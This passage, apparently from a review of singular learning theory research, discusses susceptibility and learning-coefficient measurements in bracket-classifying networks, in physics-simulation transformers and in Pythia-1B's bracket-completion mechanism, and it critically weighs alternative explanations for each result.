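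They measured susceptibilities for 1,024 examples in 30 existing networks and compared the three clearest cases of each rule. Two kinds of example stood out. "Almost nested" sequences, which have high susceptibility in the Nested networks, are correctly nested except for two surplus closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" sequences, which have high susceptibility in the Equal-Count networks, contain two more brackets of one type than the other, and the running count of closing brackets is ahead for at least as much of the sequence as that of opening brackets. Some correctly nested sequences were slightly more extreme than the "almost equal" ones, but the researchers could not see what those sequences had in common, so they used the incorrect ones.

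They then generated about 19,000 sequences of each kind, put several copies of them in the training set in place of other incorrect sequences, and trained 100 new networks on each version. They also measured how the new data changed the LLCs of 15 networks trained on the original data.

| Training data | LLC of Nested networks | LLC of Equal-Count networks | Mean score of 100 new networks |
|---|---|---|---|
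| original | – | – | 0.310 |
| more almost nested | rises substantially | hardly changes | 0.004 |
| more almost equal | falls a lot | falls less | 0.497 |

When the training data included more sequences that were almost nested, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. When it included more that were almost equal, more of the networks learned Nested. In both cases, the gap between the LLCs moved in the direction that the Bayesian explanation requires, and the researchers could measure it in networks that had never trained on the new data. This experiment is the closest this literature comes to a causal test.

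The second data set, however, was meant to raise the LLC of Equal-Count and instead lowered both LLCs. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a first-order calculation. Another possible reason, as in the example with a single weight, is that a susceptibility follows the loss on the old data, whereas they measured the new LLCs with the loss on the new data.

Another possible explanation, which doesn't involve degeneracy, is that gradient descent learns whichever feature predicts the added examples more easily. In an almost nested sequence, the brackets are out of order only in the last two places, so the sequence gives little help to a network learning to detect wrong order, while counting works. In an almost equal sequence, closing brackets often outnumber opening ones partway through, which makes wrong order easy to detect, while the totals are nearly the same.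 The added examples would also constrain the weights of the two kinds of network differently, so the LLCs would change as a by-product. Separating the explanations would require data for which the LLC and the ease of learning favour different rules. The experiment also has no control with randomly chosen or equally rare sequences. Only about 500 of 100,000 random sequences are almost nested, compared with about 3,700 that are almost equal, and Wang and Murfet attribute the difference in effect to this difference in rarity.

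The results on the original data are hard to reconcile with a posterior. Most networks learned Equal-Count and some learned Nested. If the mean score of 0.310 means that about a third learned Nested, the odds were roughly two to one in favor of Equal-Count. With 200,000 examples, log n is 12.2, so a difference of 1 between the LLCs would give odds of 200,000 to one. Odds of two to one would require a difference of about 0.06, unless the smaller terms in the free energy canceled a larger difference. A loss difference of 0.00006 nats per example would also outweigh a difference of 1 between the LLCs, and two networks that classify every example correctly can differ in loss by more than that. The random starting weights and the order of the examples probably decide much of the outcome.

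These networks also show no general preference for hierarchy. Every positive example in the original data was correctly nested, but most of the networks still learned the rule that ignores nesting.

### Networks that learn from physical systems

In physical simulations, researchers know the true rules and can often vary the data by changing a single physical parameter. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (November 2026) describes two such cases.

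In the first, a transformer with 15 million parameters learned to generate 16 × 16 grids of occupied and empty squares. Squares are occupied at random with probability p, but the data include only grids in which a connected path of occupied squares runs from bottom to top, which physicists call percolation. The network receives the squares one by one. Most are unconstrained, but some are critical, meaning that leaving one empty would make the path impossible.

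The susceptibility of the loss to p was uninformative about percolation. It was negative for small p and positive for large p, and it shrank towards zero as the network became accurate over the whole range of p from 0.35 to 0.6. The researchers then isolated the part that comes from critical squares, which was positive throughout and largest for small p. They took this to mean that sparse grids are the most useful for learning about paths. When they retrained the network on data weighted towards sparse or dense grids, it did learn path completion sooner with the sparse weighting.

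Simpler measurements predicted this less clearly. The loss did not rise or fall steadily with p, and the size of its gradient was noisy. The overlap between the gradient for a given p and the gradient at critical squares ordered the values of p consistently, but it changed sign twice. The comparison leaves out an obvious candidate, the loss at critical squares for each p. A network that ignores paths and predicts "occupied" with probability p has a loss of −log p at such a square. This is 1.05 nats at p = 0.35 and 0.51 at p = 0.6, so such a network has about twice as much to learn from each critical square in a sparse grid. Sparse grids would therefore be better even if degeneracy played no part in learning.

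The second case is a transformer with about 430,000 parameters that predicts the motion of 64 particles in a box. No natural parameter controls how often the particles collide, so the researchers introduced one, h, by multiplying the probability of each state by exp(hψ), where ψ is the total force of all collisions in that state. When only the attention heads varied, the susceptibility to h was positive early in training, so more collisions would have raised the average loss. It turned negative at about the time the network's error on colliding particles fell rapidly. The susceptibility of the whole network showed no such change.

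So the measurement can locate a new ability in a particular part of a network. But the sign changed at about the same time as the error fell, not earlier. This timing is what one would expect if the ability came first and changed the geometry. The researchers did not systematically test how the results depend on the settings of the random walks.

### A known mechanism in a model with a billion parameters

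Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, asked whether geometry matches a mechanism identified without it. They studied how Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model, completes nested brackets of several types. The model's 144 components are its attention heads and the larger processing blocks between them. By disabling and restoring components, they found 26 that carry out the task in five stages.

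The evidence for this mechanism is good. Removing the directions in which certain components write the list of brackets still open reduced accuracy on new sequences from 61% to 15%. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58% and 63%.

Ji and colleagues then measured the geometry of every component at 154 points in training. They drew random changes to the weights and kept only those that preserved the model's predictions. The usual random walks moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the predictions, and with a restraint strong enough to prevent this, the measurements reflected only the restraint. The team also replaced the loss on real data with the divergence from the model's own current predictions. This makes every checkpoint an exact minimum, which solves a standing problem with LLC estimates during training. However, the geometry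 then describes how tightly the weights determine the model's current predictions, whether or not those predictions fit the data.

Within the region they allowed, the LLC estimate depended almost entirely on the Fisher information. As in a restrained random walk, each eigenvalue of a component's Fisher matrix adds nearly ½ to the estimate if it is far above 1/(τr²) and almost nothing if it is far below, where r is the typical size of the changes and τ is the inverse temperature. The leading correction was typically 0.03% of this sum at τr² = 10⁴. The sum grew about fifteenfold as τr² rose from 10⁴ to 10⁶, because the eigenvalues decline gradually, with no gap separating the ones that matter from the rest. Vaintrob had argued that real networks would behave this way. It means that no single number can be called the learning coefficient of such a component, at least at the scales anyone can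 measure.

Ji and colleagues compared three measures with the effect of disabling a component. The figures are median rank correlations between changes from one checkpoint to the next, after controlling for overall loss, weight size and training step.

| Measure | Correlation with changes in causal effect |
|---|---|
| sum of the Fisher eigenvalues | 0.51 |
| sensitivity to scaling the component's output | 0.97 |
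| LLC-like count at τr² = 10⁶, components outside the mechanism | 0.47 |
| the same count, components of the mechanism | 0.09 |

The first correlation mostly reflects a trend that all components share. A component's Fisher sum correlated at 0.50 with the median effect over all components, almost as strongly as with the component's own effect. The second correlation is high because disabling a component means scaling its output to zero, so both quantities describe the same intervention at different sizes.

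The last row is the strongest evidence against the idea that effective dimension tracks the formation of a mechanism. The count is the measure most like an LLC, and it hardly tracked the growth of the components that do the task. Ji and colleagues explain that these components became more important by acting more strongly along directions that the predictions already constrained, which doesn't change the number of constrained directions.

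Geometry did contain some information beyond the Fisher matrix when two components varied together. In an example from Ji and colleagues, the output is a + b − ab, with a = b = 1. Setting either parameter to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. If u and v are the deviations of a and b from 1, the squared error is u²v², which is zero on the cross where u = 0 or v = 0. Each parameter looks irrelevant by itself, and only their joint geometry shows that one is a backup for the other. In Pythia-1B, a measure of such interactions correlated with the combined effect of disabling two components, beyond what the Fisher matrix predicts. The correlations were weak, between 0.14 and 0.16 for pairs from the mechanism on three new sets of inputs, compared with about 0.05 for other pairs.

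The study covers one model and one artificial task. On brackets in natural text, the agreement between the components' LLC estimates and their causal effects at the end of training fell from 0.64 to 0.16. The study also can't show whether the degeneracy or the mechanism came first. When a component gains influence for any reason, its weights affect the predictions more, so its Fisher information rises too. The same correlations would therefore appear if the change in geometry were only a by-product. Ji and colleagues compared changes over the same intervals. If degeneracy guided the formation of the mechanism, changes in the geometry of its components should predict their causal effects at later checkpoints better than current effects do. One could test this using the measurements at 154 checkpoints.
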